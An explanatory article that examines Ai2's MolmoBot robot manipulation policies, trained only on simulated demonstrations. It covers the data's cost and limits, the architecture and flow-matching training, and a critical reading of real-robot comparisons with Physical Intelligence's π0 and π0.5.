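MolmoBot-Data has by far the most environments, almost 40 times as many as RoboCasa365. It also has the most episodes, partly because they are short. Almost half of them show the Franka picking something up, which takes less than five seconds. InternData-A1 has about 30% more hours of data in far fewer episodes, which average about 42 seconds, compared with 12 in MolmoBot-Data.

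MolmoBot-Data is weakest in its number of tasks. Laboratories count tasks differently, and Ai2 itself gives a count of eight rather than six, but counting methods can't explain the gap between six tasks and RoboCasa365's 365. Ai2 varied the surroundings of a few basic skills, while RoboCasa365 covers many more activities in fewer places. To test whether all those houses improved the policies, Ai2 trained on smaller selections of the data.

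### What the demonstrations cost

In the later version of the paper, Deshpande and colleagues report about 260 successful episodes per GPU-hour (one graphics processor running for an hour). At this rate, 1.7 million episodes take about 6,500 GPU-hours. They put the cost at $0.01 to $0.02 per episode, or $17,000 to $34,000 for the whole dataset. That is about $3 to $6 per hour of robot movement, much less than a human operator's wages alone.

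The later version also makes the surprisingly modest claim that one GPU generates data 2.6 times as fast as one human operator collects it. Generating 5,704 hours of demonstrations took 6,500 GPU-hours, or 0.88 hours of robot movement per GPU-hour. An operator produces about a third of an hour of robot movement per hour of work, according to the ratio from ALOHA.

This comparison understates simulation's advantage, because GPUs are much easier to add than operators. With 100 GPUs, the number mentioned in the first version, Ai2 could generate the whole dataset in less than three days. One operator would need about 17,000 hours, or more than eight working years. A hundred operators could do it in about a month, but they would also need a hundred robots and many kitchens.

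The first version gave higher figures: 1,024 episodes per GPU-hour, 4,500 GPU-hours in total and nearly four times the speed of human collection. The first two imply 4.6 million episodes, but the dataset had 1.8 million. Perhaps the hourly rate included failed attempts. The speed comparison does follow from the 4,500 GPU-hours, which work out at about 1.3 hours of robot movement per GPU-hour. The later figures are consistent with each other.

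Neither version's total includes the work of building MolmoSpaces and writing a script for each task. Most of that work can be reused, so a laboratory that wants another million demonstrations of the same tasks pays little more than the computing costs. To add a new task, it first has to write and debug a script.

### What the generator cannot make

Deshpande and colleagues limited the generator to rigid objects and objects with hinges or slides, because current simulators handle these well enough. They say that tasks involving cloth, rope and food remain out of reach because these materials change shape when a robot grips them, and that liquids and loose grains need a different kind of physics. They also exclude contact-rich tasks, such as putting a peg in a hole. Success in these tasks depends on small forces between surfaces in constant contact, and a simulator that gets the forces slightly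 wrong would teach the policy the wrong movements. MolmoBot-Data therefore contains no demonstrations of folding a towel, pouring rice or pushing a plug into a socket.

The scripts also limit what the dataset can show. Each one starts with a grasp from the list, so there are no demonstrations of a robot dealing with an object that has no usable grasp. A person might pick up a credit card by first sliding it over the edge of the table, but none of the seven phases allows for that. The scripts also can't move a box aside to reach the mug behind it. In teleoperation, the operator can use such tricks when needed, without anyone having planned for them.

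Discarding failed episodes further reduces the variety of the data. If a shelf is so cramped that the script keeps failing, the program discards the attempts, and the policy gets fewer examples of cramped shelves than of open tables. The retries reduce this effect by preserving some of the difficult cases.

Deshpande and colleagues hope that better physics simulators, and generative models that predict how a scene will change, will extend their method to soft objects and contact-rich tasks. Even in a better simulator, something would still have to control the robot. Putting a mug in a bowl breaks down into seven movements, but listing the movements for folding a shirt is much harder.

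## The three MolmoBot models and how they were trained

Ai2 trained three types of policy to imitate the simulated demonstrations, using ordinary colour images. The main one, MolmoBot, has more than four billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The other two, MolmoBot-Pi0 and MolmoBot-SPOC, are smaller.

### From camera images to joint movements

MolmoBot consists of an image encoder, a language model and an action head. The encoder and language model, which form the backbone, come from Molmo2-4B, the smallest version of Ai2's model for images and video. Ai2 added the action head to produce the robot's movements.

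MolmoBot's image encoder, Google's SigLIP2, divides each camera image into small patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. A connector then merges each two-by-two square of patches into one list, called a token, which leaves 192 tokens per image. For video, Molmo2 normally merges nine patches into each token to save computing. MolmoBot treats each camera image as a separate still and merges only four, which keeps more detail and probably helps the robot grip thin parts such as a mug's rim.

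The language model takes in the tokens from all cameras, short text labels that tell the images apart, and the words of the instruction. In each layer, the tokens exchange information through a mechanism called attention. In an ordinary language model, a token can draw only on the tokens before it. Clark, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Molmo2* that letting image tokens also draw on later ones, including those from other images, could improve performance. MolmoBot keeps this arrangement, so information about the mug can pass in both directions between the wrist camera's view and the shoulder camera's.

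MolmoBot passes the language model's intermediate results to the action head instead of having the language model write an answer. The action head is a diffusion transformer, a type of network first developed for generating images from noise. It has as many layers as the language model, and each layer uses the results of the matching language-model layer. Early layers in such models tend to preserve more visual detail and later ones more of the meaning, so the head has access to both. Both are needed to work out which object is the mug and exactly where its rim is. The joint angles bypass the language model. A small network converts them into the same format as the tokens, and every layer of the head can use them.

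The head predicts the next 16 steps of the movement. For the Franka, each step has eight numbers, seven for the joints and one for the gripper, so an action chunk has 128 numbers. The arm carries out the first eight steps, then the policy makes a new prediction from new images. Deshpande and colleagues took this practice from ALOHA, the teleoperation system. At 15 steps a second, eight steps last about half a second, so a 17-second task requires about 32 predictions. If the mug slips just after a prediction, the arm continues the predicted movement for up to half a second. On the RB-Y1, which runs at 10 steps a second in simulation, eight steps last 0.8 seconds.

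Prediction time also matters. Ai2 reports about 180 milliseconds per prediction for the basic version of MolmoAct 2, its later robot model, which also combines a Molmo2 backbone with flow matching. If MolmoBot is about as fast, each prediction takes about a third as long as eight steps.

MolmoBot outputs joint positions. Many other policies output a position for the hand, which a separate program converts into joint angles by inverse kinematics. That calculation takes time and can become unstable in some poses, such as when the arm is fully stretched. For the Franka, Ai2 trained one version that predicts absolute joint positions and another that predicts changes from the current position. The absolute version worked better on the real arm. For the RB-Y1, Ai2 used only changes in joint position, together with speeds for the wheeled base.

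A user can also mark the mug and the bowl in the image, and the policy then receives their coordinates along with the instruction. This suits the backbone, Molmo2, because it had already learned to answer questions by pointing at objects.

### Flow matching step by step

The action head generates a movement by starting with random numbers and changing them step by step until they form a usable action chunk. To train it, the program takes the recorded action a, draws random noise ε from a bell curve and mixes the two:

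x_t = t·a + (1 − t)·ε

The number t runs from 0 to 1. At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the recorded action. As t increases, x_t moves along a straight line from ε to a, and its rate of change is always a − ε. The network receives x_t, t, the joint angles and the backbone's results for the images and instruction, and has to predict this direction. Training reduces the squared error:

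error = (predicted direction − (a − ε))²

For example, if the recorded target for one joint is 0.8 and the noise is −0.2, the mixture at t = 0.25 is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.2) = 0.05. The correct direction is 0.8 − (−0.2) = 1.0. If the network predicts 0.9, the squared error is 0.01. The program does this for all the numbers in the chunk at once.

On the robot there is no recorded action, so the policy starts from noise and follows its own predictions. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, do this in ten equal steps:

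new x = old x + 0.1 × predicted direction

In the one-joint example, ten perfect predictions of 1.0 would take the value from −0.2 to 0.8. Black and colleagues print the training target with the opposite sign, as ε − a. This must be a slip, because adding ε − a at each step would move the value away from the action.

The formulas also explain how flow matching avoids the average of two good movements. Suppose that half the demonstrations pass a mug on the left, with a joint position of −1, and half pass it on the right, with a position of +1. A network that predicted the position directly would minimise its squared error by answering 0. With flow matching, the best prediction is

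direction = (m − x) / (1 − t)

where m is the average of the recorded actions that could have produced the mixture x, weighted by how likely each one is. At the start, x is pure noise and contains no information about the side, so m is 0. If x has reached 0.4 by t = 0.5, +1 is about five times as likely as −1. This makes m about 0.66 and the direction about +0.53, so the next step increases x and makes +1 more likely still. By the end, m is practically 1. In this symmetrical case, any positive starting noise leads to the right and any negative noise to the left.

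### Why Ai2 used eight noise levels

For each recorded moment in training, Ai2 mixed the action with noise at eight different values of t. This takes much less computation than training on eight separate moments, because the backbone's results don't depend on the noise. The program can run the images and instruction through the large backbone once, and run only the much smaller action head eight times.

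If one run of the head took a tenth as much compute as one run of the backbone, eight separate calculations would take as much compute as 8.8 backbone runs, and the shared version would take as much as 1.8. Each training step used a batch of 1,024 recorded moments, which gave 8,192 noisy action chunks.

More noise levels give a steadier estimate of how well the network handles a scene, but they add no new scenes. Deshpande and colleagues say the method made training converge faster and improved accuracy, though in their tests the benefit of using eight levels was clearer in simulation than on the real arm.

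The same computation can be saved while the robot is working. Black and colleagues store the backbone's results for the current images and recalculate only the action part in each of the ten steps that turn noise into movement.

### The training schedule

Ai2 first trained MolmoBot-Img, the version that receives only current images. Training took 200,000 steps for the Franka and 100,000 for the RB-Y1. Ai2 adjusted the parameters of the language model and the action head but left those of the image encoder and the connector unchanged. The learning rate, which controls the size of the adjustments, rose to 0.00001 over 2,000 steps for the language model but only 200 for the action head, presumably because large early adjustments could damage what the language model had already learned.

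Ai2 also set how often each task appeared in training. From these shares and the batch size, one can estimate how often training used each recorded moment. The estimates below use the number of moments from the first version of the paper:

| Robot and task | Share of training | Recorded moments | Average uses of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franka, pick | 20% | 56.9 million | 0.7 |
| Franka, pick-and-place | 45% | 143.9 million | 0.6 |
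| Franka, place next to an object | 20% | 54.7 million | 0.7 |
| Franka, place by colour | 15% | 7.5 million | 4.1 |
| RB-Y1, open a door | 20% | 19.5 million | 1.1 |
| RB-Y1, open a drawer, cabinet or appliance | 20% | 6.9 million | 3.0 |
| RB-Y1, pick | 30% | 7.5 million | 4.1 |
| RB-Y1, pick-and-place | 30% | 2.4 million | 12.8 |

The Franka model's training ended before it had used most of its data. Neighbouring moments in a demonstration are almost identical, so training probably still covered nearly every demonstration. The RB-Y1 model trained on its pick-and-place moments about 13 times, because that task made up a large share of the training but had very few demonstrations. This repetition increases the risk that the policy memorises particular scenes instead of learning a general skill.

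Ordinary pick-and-place tasks made up 45% of the Franka's training. Demonstrations with the robot mounted at a random height accounted for 35 percentage points, and those at the standard height of the DROID setup accounted for the other 10. Varying the height prepares the policy for tables that are higher or lower than usual.

Within each demonstration, Ai2 trained on moments from a retried grasp three times as often as ordinary ones, and on moments from a successful grasp or the completion of a task twice as often. Closing the gripper takes half a second, or about 3% of a 17-second demonstration, but the task often depends on those few moments of contact. Without this weighting, the policy would mostly practice moving through empty space.

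The extra weight on completion gives the policy more examples of completed tasks, which should help it learn when to stop. After putting the mug in the bowl, the arm returns to its starting pose, where the scene looks much like the beginning of the task, so the policy might otherwise grasp the mug again.

Ai2 also altered the training images at random, changing their colours and sharpness, blurring some, reducing the number of colour levels and turning some to greyscale. It varied the lens distortion for the RB-Y1's wide-angle head camera. These changes add to the variation in lighting, surfaces and camera positions in the simulated scenes, and take almost no extra work because they don't require a new recording.

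Besides the general RB-Y1 model in the table, Ai2 trained a specialist model only on opening doors. Ai2 describes this model as "Multitask" on its download page, so anyone who downloads it should check which model they have.

### Versions with earlier images

A single image doesn't show which way things are moving. If the gripper is just above the mug, the arm could be about to grasp it or have just failed to lift it. The flagship version, MolmoBot (F=2), therefore receives current images and images from eight steps earlier. A third version also receives images from 16 steps earlier, which is about one second on the Franka.

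The robot carries out eight steps between predictions, so the images from eight steps earlier are the ones the policy used for its previous prediction. This lets the policy compare the scene before and after its latest movement and, in principle, detect that a mug, for example, stayed on the table while the gripper went up.

Ai2 made both versions by training the finished MolmoBot-Img for another 50,000 steps, which took less compute than starting again. The flagship therefore had 25% more training on the Franka than MolmoBot-Img, so any advantage over that model may come partly from the longer training rather than the earlier images.

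### MolmoBot-Pi0, a copy of π0 with different data

Ai2 trained MolmoBot-Pi0 to help determine whether any advantage MolmoBot has over π0 comes from its data, its backbone or its action head. MolmoBot-Pi0 has π0's architecture and uses Physical Intelligence's public code. Both models start from PaliGemma, a Google model pretrained on images and text. Physical Intelligence then trained π0 on real-robot data, while Ai2 trained MolmoBot-Pi0 only on its simulated Franka demonstrations.

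PaliGemma has three billion parameters, and the π0 architecture adds an action expert, a separate set of 300 million parameters for joint angles and movements. The expert's tokens can use information from the image and text tokens in every layer, so π0, like MolmoBot, uses intermediate results throughout the backbone. The main difference is that the expert's tokens in π0 take part in the backbone's own attention, whereas MolmoBot has a separate network with its own attention layers.

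Ai2 trained MolmoBot-Pi0 for 200,000 steps with batches of 1,024, the same as MolmoBot-Img, but with a learning rate five times as high. The model predicts absolute joint positions. Ai2 froze its image encoder so that it would not adapt to peculiarities of the simulated images, and left the remaining settings at π0's defaults. With these defaults, the model trains more often on noisier mixtures of the recorded action and random noise. Noisier mixtures contain less information about the action, so the network has to rely more on the images and the instruction.

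Deshpande and colleagues argue that only the data can explain a difference in performance between MolmoBot-Pi0 and π0, because the architectures are identical. This is a little too strong, since the frozen encoder is also a difference in training. The datasets also differ in size and variety, not only in whether they are simulated. Black and colleagues trained π0 on over 10,000 hours of robot data, including their own recordings of seven robot configurations performing 68 tasks, such as folding laundry and assembling boxes. MolmoBot-Pi0 was trained on less than half as many hours, all of one arm picking things up and putting them down. A pick-and-place test therefore compares a narrow simulated dataset made for such tasks with a broad real one. It can show that Ai2's data are good preparation for the test, but not that simulated data are generally better than real data.

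π0.5 is a less suitable partner for this comparison. Physical Intelligence added other changes, such as predicting intermediate goals and training on several kinds of data together. Even so, a comparison with π0.5 is useful for anyone who wants to know which available model works best.

MolmoBot-Pi0 and MolmoBot-Img were trained on the same mix of demonstrations, but they differ in backbone, action head and learning rate. Comparing them therefore can't show which of these differences makes one better.

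### MolmoBot-SPOC, a small model that chooses from 256 values

MolmoBot-SPOC has 108 million trainable parameters, roughly a fortieth of the flagship's size. Ai2 adapted it from SPOC, the navigation model trained in simulated houses. MolmoBot-SPOC uses a small SigLIP2 encoder for images and a separate SigLIP encoder for the instruction, with no large language model between these encoders and the part that predicts movements. The 108 million figure presumably excludes the two encoders, whose parameters stay fixed.

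The image encoder divides a 256-by-256-pixel image into 16-by-16-pixel patches, which gives 256 tokens. MolmoBot-SPOC keeps all of them, so it has more tokens per image than the flagship, though it has much less capacity to interpret them. It receives only current images and joint angles, and optionally marked points and images from the start of the task.

MolmoBot-SPOC uses classification instead of flow matching. Ai2 divided the possible values of each joint into 256 bins, and the model predicts a probability for each bin. Each bin holds about 0.4% of the training data, so the bins are narrow where values are common and wide where they are rare. This lets the model control a joint more finely near the positions it occupies most often than elsewhere. Ai2 also cut off the most extreme 1% of values at each end so that a few unusual movements would not widen the range the bins had to cover.

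The training error for one number is −log p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the recorded bin. A model that assigned equal probability to all 256 bins would have an error of about 5.5, and one that assigned 50% to the recorded bin would have an error of about 0.7.

The original SPOC predicted its actions one at a time, each depending on those before it. For the Franka's 16 steps of eight numbers, this would require 128 runs of the part that produces the actions. MolmoBot-SPOC has a slot for each of the 128 numbers and fills them all in a single run. The slots exchange information during the calculation, which helps coordinate the joints.

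Classification also avoids averaging a movement to the left with one to the right, because the model can assign a high probability to two separate bins. But the model picks each number separately, so if both routes around a mug are equally likely, it could pick the left-hand position for one joint and the right-hand position for another. Flow matching reduces this risk by adjusting the whole chunk together over several steps.

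A small model is useful on a robot that has to carry its own computer. Ai2 also hopes to improve MolmoBot-SPOC in future work by reinforcement learning, in which a policy attempts tasks in the simulator and training favours the behaviour that succeeds. This requires a very large number of attempts, which would take a lot of computation with a model of four billion parameters. Deshpande and colleagues mention earlier work in which reinforcement learning brought large gains.

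For the RB-Y1, Ai2 trained two versions of MolmoBot-SPOC. One was trained equally on pick and pick-and-place tasks. The other was trained 55% on doors and 45% on drawers, cabinets and appliances. The flagship's general RB-Y1 model was trained on all these tasks together, so comparing it with MolmoBot-SPOC reflects differences in training tasks as well as size.

### What "only in simulation" covers

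Ai2 says on its download page that it trained the flagship tabletop model "without any real robot data". That is true of all three types of policy, but all three include parts that had already been trained on real images and text. The flagship's backbone had also been trained on real video.

Clark and colleagues built Molmo2 by combining an existing image encoder with Qwen3, a language model by Alibaba, and training the combination in three stages. In the first, 60% of the examples were detailed image descriptions, 30% were exercises in pointing at things in images, and 10% were text. The second stage added video and questions about several images at once, and the third used longer videos. The new material included 104,000 videos with descriptions averaging 924 words, and more than 650,000 requests to point at something in a video.

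The pointing exercises are particularly relevant to robots because a policy told to "put the banana in the black bowl" has to find the banana and the right bowl in the image. Molmo2 could already do much of this before it was trained on any simulated demonstrations. The demonstrations then had to train it to use that ability to produce joint movements.

Some of the videos probably show robots, since Clark and colleagues drew on large collections of web video. Such videos contain no joint angles or commands, so a policy can't imitate them as it would a demonstration. They also don't record force or friction. Pretraining on images and video can therefore help a policy recognise a real mug, but it helps much less with the physical side of the sim-to-real gap.

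Freezing the image encoders preserved what they had learned from real photographs. If an encoder already represents a real mug and a simulated one similarly, the rest of the policy can learn from the simulated mug and still handle the real one. Further training on simulated images might have weakened this similarity. So MolmoBot's success on real robots is evidence for combining real images and text with simulated movement, but it doesn't show that a policy could learn to see from simulated images alone. MolmoBot-SPOC depends least on earlier training because it has no pretrained language model, but its image encoder also comes from SigLIP2.

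This pretraining gives Ai2 no special advantage over Physical Intelligence, whose π0 started from PaliGemma, a model also trained on real images and text. The two approaches differ in where the robot movements in their training data came from, and Ai2 set out to test that difference.

The use of Qwen3 limits how much of the flagship other researchers can reproduce. They can repeat the robot training with Ai2's data and code, but Alibaba has not published the text Qwen3 was trained on. Clark and colleagues also made a seven-billion-parameter Molmo2 with OLMo, Ai2's fully open language model. Ai2 built MolmoBot on the smaller version, which uses Qwen3, so its criticism of closed training data also applies to part of MolmoBot.

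## Tabletop tests on real robot arms

Deshpande and colleagues ran their main real-world test on Franka arms in the DROID setup. They compared three of Ai2's policies (the flagship MolmoBot, MolmoBot-Img and MolmoBot-Pi0) with Physical Intelligence's π0 and π0.5. They used versions of π0 and π0.5 already fine-tuned on the DROID dataset, so all five policies could control the arm without further training.

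### Four rooms and forty tasks

The test took place in four rooms at two institutions, with three arms. Each room had ten pick-and-place tasks, and every policy attempted each task three times, so each policy had 30 trials per room and 120 in total.

| Room | Objects to move | Where they go | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workroom | Tape, wooden spoon, timer, blue mug, copper mug | Tray, box | Other objects beside the target |
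| Kitchen | Mug, computer mouse, apple, banana | Brown bowl, black bowl | One object at a time in eight tasks, all four in the other two |
| Bedroom | Pill bottle, lint roller, banana, tennis ball | Towel, basket | On a bed, with extra clutter in two tasks |
| Office | Knife, banana, marker, scissors, carrot, screwdriver, computer mouse, mug | Seven receptacles, including a plate and a mug | Ten different pairings, with varying clutter |

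The office was at a different institution from the other rooms. The external camera also had a different view in each room.

In the workroom and the bedroom, every object had to go into or onto each of the two receptacles in different tasks. A policy that ignored the instruction and always chose the basket could therefore succeed in at most half of the bedroom trials. The kitchen is a weaker test of language understanding because the brown bowl was the correct receptacle in nine of the ten tasks.

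A trial counted as a success if the policy put the named object stably in or on the right receptacle and it stayed there for "a reasonable amount of time". Each trial was limited to 900 steps, or 60 seconds. A simulated pick-and-place demonstration averages about 17 seconds, so a policy that missed the object had time to try again. A trial failed if the policy ran out of time or behaved unsafely before meeting the goal, such as by causing a high-speed collision.

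The evaluators had to decide what was stable, reasonable or unsafe. Deshpande and colleagues don't say whether they knew which policy was controlling the arm. Knowing this can't have changed many verdicts when a banana was either in the bowl or on the table, but it could have affected borderline cases and how carefully the evaluators reset the scene.

### Results by room

| Policy | Workroom | Kitchen | Bedroom | Office | Total | Success rate | 95% interval |
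|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot (flagship) | 27 | 21 | 26 | 21 | 95 | 79.2% | 69–89% |
| MolmoBot-Img | 23 | 26 | 20 | 18 | 87 | 72.5% | 61–84% |
| MolmoBot-Pi0 | 18 | 16 | 7 | 15 | 56 | 46.7% | 34–60% |
| π0.5 | 8 | 19 | 3 | 17 | 47 | 39.2% | 28–50% |
| π0 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 11 | 9.2% | 3–16% |

The room columns show successes out of 30. The intervals are calculated from the scores on the 40 tasks, not from 120 separate trials, because three attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. This makes the intervals somewhat wider.

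The flagship leads π0.5 by 40 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 24 to 56, so the lead is very unlikely to be due to chance. It beat π0.5 on 28 tasks, tied on eight and did worse on four. Ai2 also tested the version of MolmoBot that receives images from two earlier moments, which succeeded in 75.0% of trials. The headline figure is the best result from three versions, but even the weakest version, MolmoBot-Img, beat π0.5 by 33 points.

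The task-by-task results in the MolmoBot paper give π0.5 47 successes in 120 real-world trials, or 39.2%. One sentence in the appendix puts the rate at 31.3%, which must be left over from an earlier draft, because no whole number of successes out of 120 gives that rate.

The lead varies widely by room, from 77 points in the bedroom and 63 in the workroom to 13 in the office and 7 in the kitchen. In the kitchen and office combined, the flagship succeeded in 42 of 60 trials and π0.5 in 36, a difference that could easily be chance. The average lead of 40 points is therefore a poor guide to results in a new room, and a laboratory whose table resembles the office might see hardly any difference between the two policies.

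### Where the policies failed

The flagship's strangest result is in the kitchen. With the mug alone on the table, it put the mug in the brown bowl in all six trials. When the apple, banana and computer mouse were there too, it failed in all six, three with the brown bowl and three with the black one. The kitchen trials can be divided by arrangement:

| Policy | One object between the bowls (of 12) | One object near the wrong bowl (of 12) | All objects on the table (of 6) |
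|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoBot (flagship) | 10 | 11 | 0 |
| MolmoBot-Img | 11 | 11 | 4 |
| MolmoBot-Pi0 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| π0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Clutter in general can't explain the kitchen failures. In the cluttered bedroom tasks, the flagship put the banana in the right place in all six trials. In the workroom, where the two mugs and the timer stood together, it succeeded in 16 of 18 trials and mostly picked the mug of the right colour. The particular arrangement in the kitchen may have caused the failures, for example through the position of the mug among the other objects. The published counts don't show whether the flagship took the wrong object, chose the wrong bowl or never managed a grasp. The six trials cover only two tasks, so they are weak evidence of a general fault, but they show that the flagship can fail repeatedly at a task it seems able to do reliably.

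π0.5 has a different weakness. With the object between the bowls, it was as good as Ai2's policies. When the object was further from the centre and closer to the wrong bowl, its successes fell from 11 of 12 to 4, while the flagship's hardly changed. The two policies' similar totals in the kitchen therefore hide a clear advantage for the flagship with awkwardly placed objects and a clear advantage for π0.5 in the clutter.

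Other failures have more obvious explanations. The flagship put the lint roller on the towel in all three trials but never got it into the basket. It could evidently grasp the roller, so it probably had trouble fitting a long object through the basket's opening. Putting a marker into a mug, which doesn't allow the several centimetres of error that a towel does, was one of the three hardest tasks. The five policies managed it only twice in 15 trials, once with the flagship and once with π0.5.

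### How much of the gap comes from the data

MolmoBot-Pi0 has the same architecture as π0 and was trained on Ai2's simulated demonstrations. Ai2 called the comparison between the two models "apples-to-apples" and said it isolates the effect of synthetic data. MolmoBot-Pi0 succeeded 56 times and π0 11 times, with a 95% interval of about 25 to 50 percentage points for the difference in success rate. MolmoBot-Pi0 did worse than π0 on only one task, putting a carrot in a basket.

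The training settings also differed, for example in the frozen image encoder, but they are unlikely to account for five times as many successes. The data probably explain most of the difference. Ai2's demonstrations are both simulated and much narrower than Physical Intelligence's, so it is unclear which property of the data matters.

In almost four-fifths of the roughly 4,800 hours of demonstrations for MolmoBot-Pi0, the arm puts one object in, on or next to another, which is nearly the same task as in the test. DROID, the main public source of real demonstrations for this setup, has far fewer hours, spread over many more tasks.

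The comparison therefore can't show that an hour of simulated data is as useful as an hour of real data. Testing that would require training the same model on as many real pick-and-place demonstrations from equally varied places, and no such dataset exists. Ai2 could fairly reply that the purpose of simulation is to avoid having to record one.

The comparison with π0.5 is much less favourable to the simulated data. MolmoBot-Pi0 succeeded in nine more trials than π0.5, a lead of 7.5 points, with a 95% interval from 7 points behind to 22 ahead. It did better in the workroom and the bedroom but worse in the kitchen and the office. Deshpande and colleagues describe it as competitive with π0.5, which is fair. In this test, replacing π0's training data with Ai2's brought 45 more successes, while Physical Intelligence's changes from π0 to π0.5 brought 36 more without Ai2's simulated data.

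The flagship succeeded in 79.2% of trials and π0.5 in 39.2%, a gap of 48 successes. The flagship also had 39 more successes than MolmoBot-Pi0, which learned from the same simulated demonstrations. Most of the gap must therefore come from differences other than the robot data, such as the Molmo2 backbone, the action head, the earlier images or the flagship's longer training.

The bedroom is the clearest case. π0, π0.5 and MolmoBot-Pi0, which all start from the PaliGemma model, succeeded 0, 3 and 7 times there. The flagship and MolmoBot-Img, which start from Molmo2, succeeded 26 and 20 times. Nearly all the other tests were on tables, so the bed may have looked unfamiliar, and models built on Molmo2 may work better in unfamiliar scenes. Whatever the reason, Ai2's demonstrations alone were not enough for good results on the bed.

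The flagship policy had never received a real-robot demonstration, yet it succeeded in almost four-fifths of its trials in real rooms. That is still an impressive demonstration of zero-shot transfer, regardless of how well π0.5 did. The comparison with π0.5 is relevant to the stronger claim that simulated data can replace real data or even improve on it, and the evidence for that claim is mixed.

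### The camera objection

Deshpande and colleagues acknowledge that they may have given their own policies an advantage by using a different camera view in each room. The external cameras in the DROID dataset stand mostly behind the robot's left or right shoulder, so a policy trained on DROID may do badly when the camera is somewhere else. Ai2's policies were trained on far more viewpoints, because its program placed simulated cameras almost anywhere around the work area.

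To check this, they looked at the kitchen separately, because its camera was in a DROID-style position over the shoulder. They compared the kitchen results with each policy's average for all four rooms, but that average includes the kitchen. Comparing the kitchen with the other three rooms makes the differences clearer:

| Policy | Kitchen | Other three rooms | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
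| MolmoBot (flagship) | 70% | 82% | −12 |
| MolmoBot-Img | 87% | 68% | +19 |
| MolmoBot-Pi0 | 53% | 44% | +9 |
| π0.5 | 63% | 31% | +32 |
| π0 | 20% | 6% | +14 |

Deshpande and colleagues argue that Physical Intelligence's two models are much more sensitive to camera position than Ai2's policies, since both models improved greatly in the kitchen while Ai2's policies showed smaller changes, some better and some worse. They also argue that Ai2's policies "still comfortably outperform all baselines" with the familiar camera, so camera position can't fully explain their lead.

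The second conclusion is too strong for the real-robot results. In the kitchen, the flagship succeeded in 21 of 30 trials and π0.5 in 19, a difference too small to be evidence of a lead. MolmoBot-Img succeeded in 26, but its 95% interval, again calculated by task, runs from 4 percentage points behind π0.5 to 51 ahead. MolmoBot-Pi0, with 16 successes, and the small MolmoBot-SPOC, with 11 in its only real-world pick-and-place test, both did worse than π0.5. The researchers also cite the flagship's very large lead in a simulated test with a fixed shoulder camera, but that test used the same simulator in which Ai2 had made the flagship's training data.

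The first conclusion is plausible but hard to verify, because the kitchen also had its own objects, bowls and lighting. MolmoBot-Img had practised with every sort of viewpoint, yet it improved by more points there than π0 did, so the kitchen may simply have been easier for some policies. π0.5 did almost as well in the office, with 17 successes, even though Deshpande and colleagues count only the kitchen as having a DROID-style camera. If an unfamiliar viewpoint were enough to make π0.5 fail, it should have failed in the office too.

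A better test would repeat the same ten tasks in one room with the camera in several positions. The camera's position probably explains part of π0.5's poor results in the workroom and the bedroom, but nobody can tell how much until someone runs that test.

The objection matters little to someone who has to put a camera wherever there is space, because a policy that tolerates odd viewpoints is better for them and the four-room average is a reasonable measure. For a laboratory that can mount its camera over the robot's shoulder, the kitchen result is more relevant, and the choice between the flagship and π0.5 made little difference there. The objection is more serious for the dispute about simulated and real data. If the lead came from varied cameras, it would show the value of varying the cameras, which a team could also do when recording real demonstrations, although it would have to set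 them up by hand.

### A second test at Ai2

Two months after the MolmoBot announcement, another Ai2 team tested MolmoBot and π0.5 again. *MolmoAct2* (Fang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) compared them with the team's new model, MolmoAct 2, which had learned from real-robot data. The version tested was fine-tuned on a filtered part of DROID. Each policy attempted five tasks in a kitchen with the DROID setup. It tried each task 15 times, five times in each of three arrangements of the objects.

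| Task | MolmoBot | π0.5 | MolmoAct 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple on a plate | 13 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Pipette in a tray | 8 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| Red cube inside a roll of tape | 5 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Knife in a box | 6 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Several objects in a bowl (partial credit) | 28.6% | 46.2% | 62.0% |
| Average | 48.4% | 45.2% | 87.1% |

MolmoBot led π0.5 by 3 points in this test, down from 40 in the earlier one. The tests used different tasks, so the smaller lead doesn't refute the earlier result, but it is further evidence that the lead depends on the conditions.

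The camera placement makes the small lead more surprising. Fang and colleagues write that they chose camera positions at random, without matching any dataset, and that the positions were the same for all three models. Presumably they picked a position at random and then kept it. If MolmoBot's main advantage were its tolerance of odd viewpoints, this setup should have favoured it. Yet MolmoAct 2, whose final training used DROID's limited range of viewpoints, succeeded in 56 of the 60 trials on the first four tasks. Evidently, a policy trained on real-robot data can still work with an unfamiliar camera.

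The results depended heavily on how the objects were arranged. On the first four tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 25 of 40 trials in the first two arrangements, and MolmoBot in only 16. In the third, π0.5 succeeded in 2 of 20 and MolmoBot in 16 of 20. MolmoBot's small overall lead comes entirely from that third arrangement. In the earlier kitchen test, π0.5 similarly did poorly with objects far from the centre. Perhaps the third arrangement also put objects where people rarely placed them when recording DROID. But MolmoBot did poorly in the first two arrangements, where it succeeded in only 2 of 20 trials on the cube and knife tasks.

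On the task with several objects, MolmoBot scored 28.6%, lower than π0.5, although it did better than π0.5 on three of the four tasks with one object. Its narrow training probably contributed, since each of its pick-and-place demonstrations ends after one object, while this task requires the robot to return for the next.

This retest is not independent, because Fang, Jiafei Duan, Dieter Fox, Farhadi and Krishna are authors of both papers. The team also chose the tasks and had a reason to want MolmoAct 2 to do well, so the new model's large lead needs confirmation elsewhere. The team had less reason to favour either MolmoBot or π0.5 over the other, so that comparison is more believable.

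### No test yet by an outside group

When Ai2 released MolmoBot, it invited other researchers to try the models on their own robots and said it was ["especially eager to see where it breaks"]. As of early December 2026, no group without ties to Ai2 seems to have published a test on a real robot. *Atomic Policy* (2026) uses MolmoBot as a starting point and a baseline, but for a pick-and-place task in the simulator.

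MolmoBot could be tested independently through the network of laboratories introduced in *RoboArena* (2025), which compares policies on real arms in the DROID setup. An evaluator chooses a task and runs two policies on it without knowing which is which, and the results of many such pairs give a ranking. Unlike in Ai2's test, the developers would not choose the tasks and the evaluators could not favour a policy. The evaluation would also cover many more than four rooms. MolmoBot's weights are public and it runs on the same hardware, so entering it should be fairly easy.

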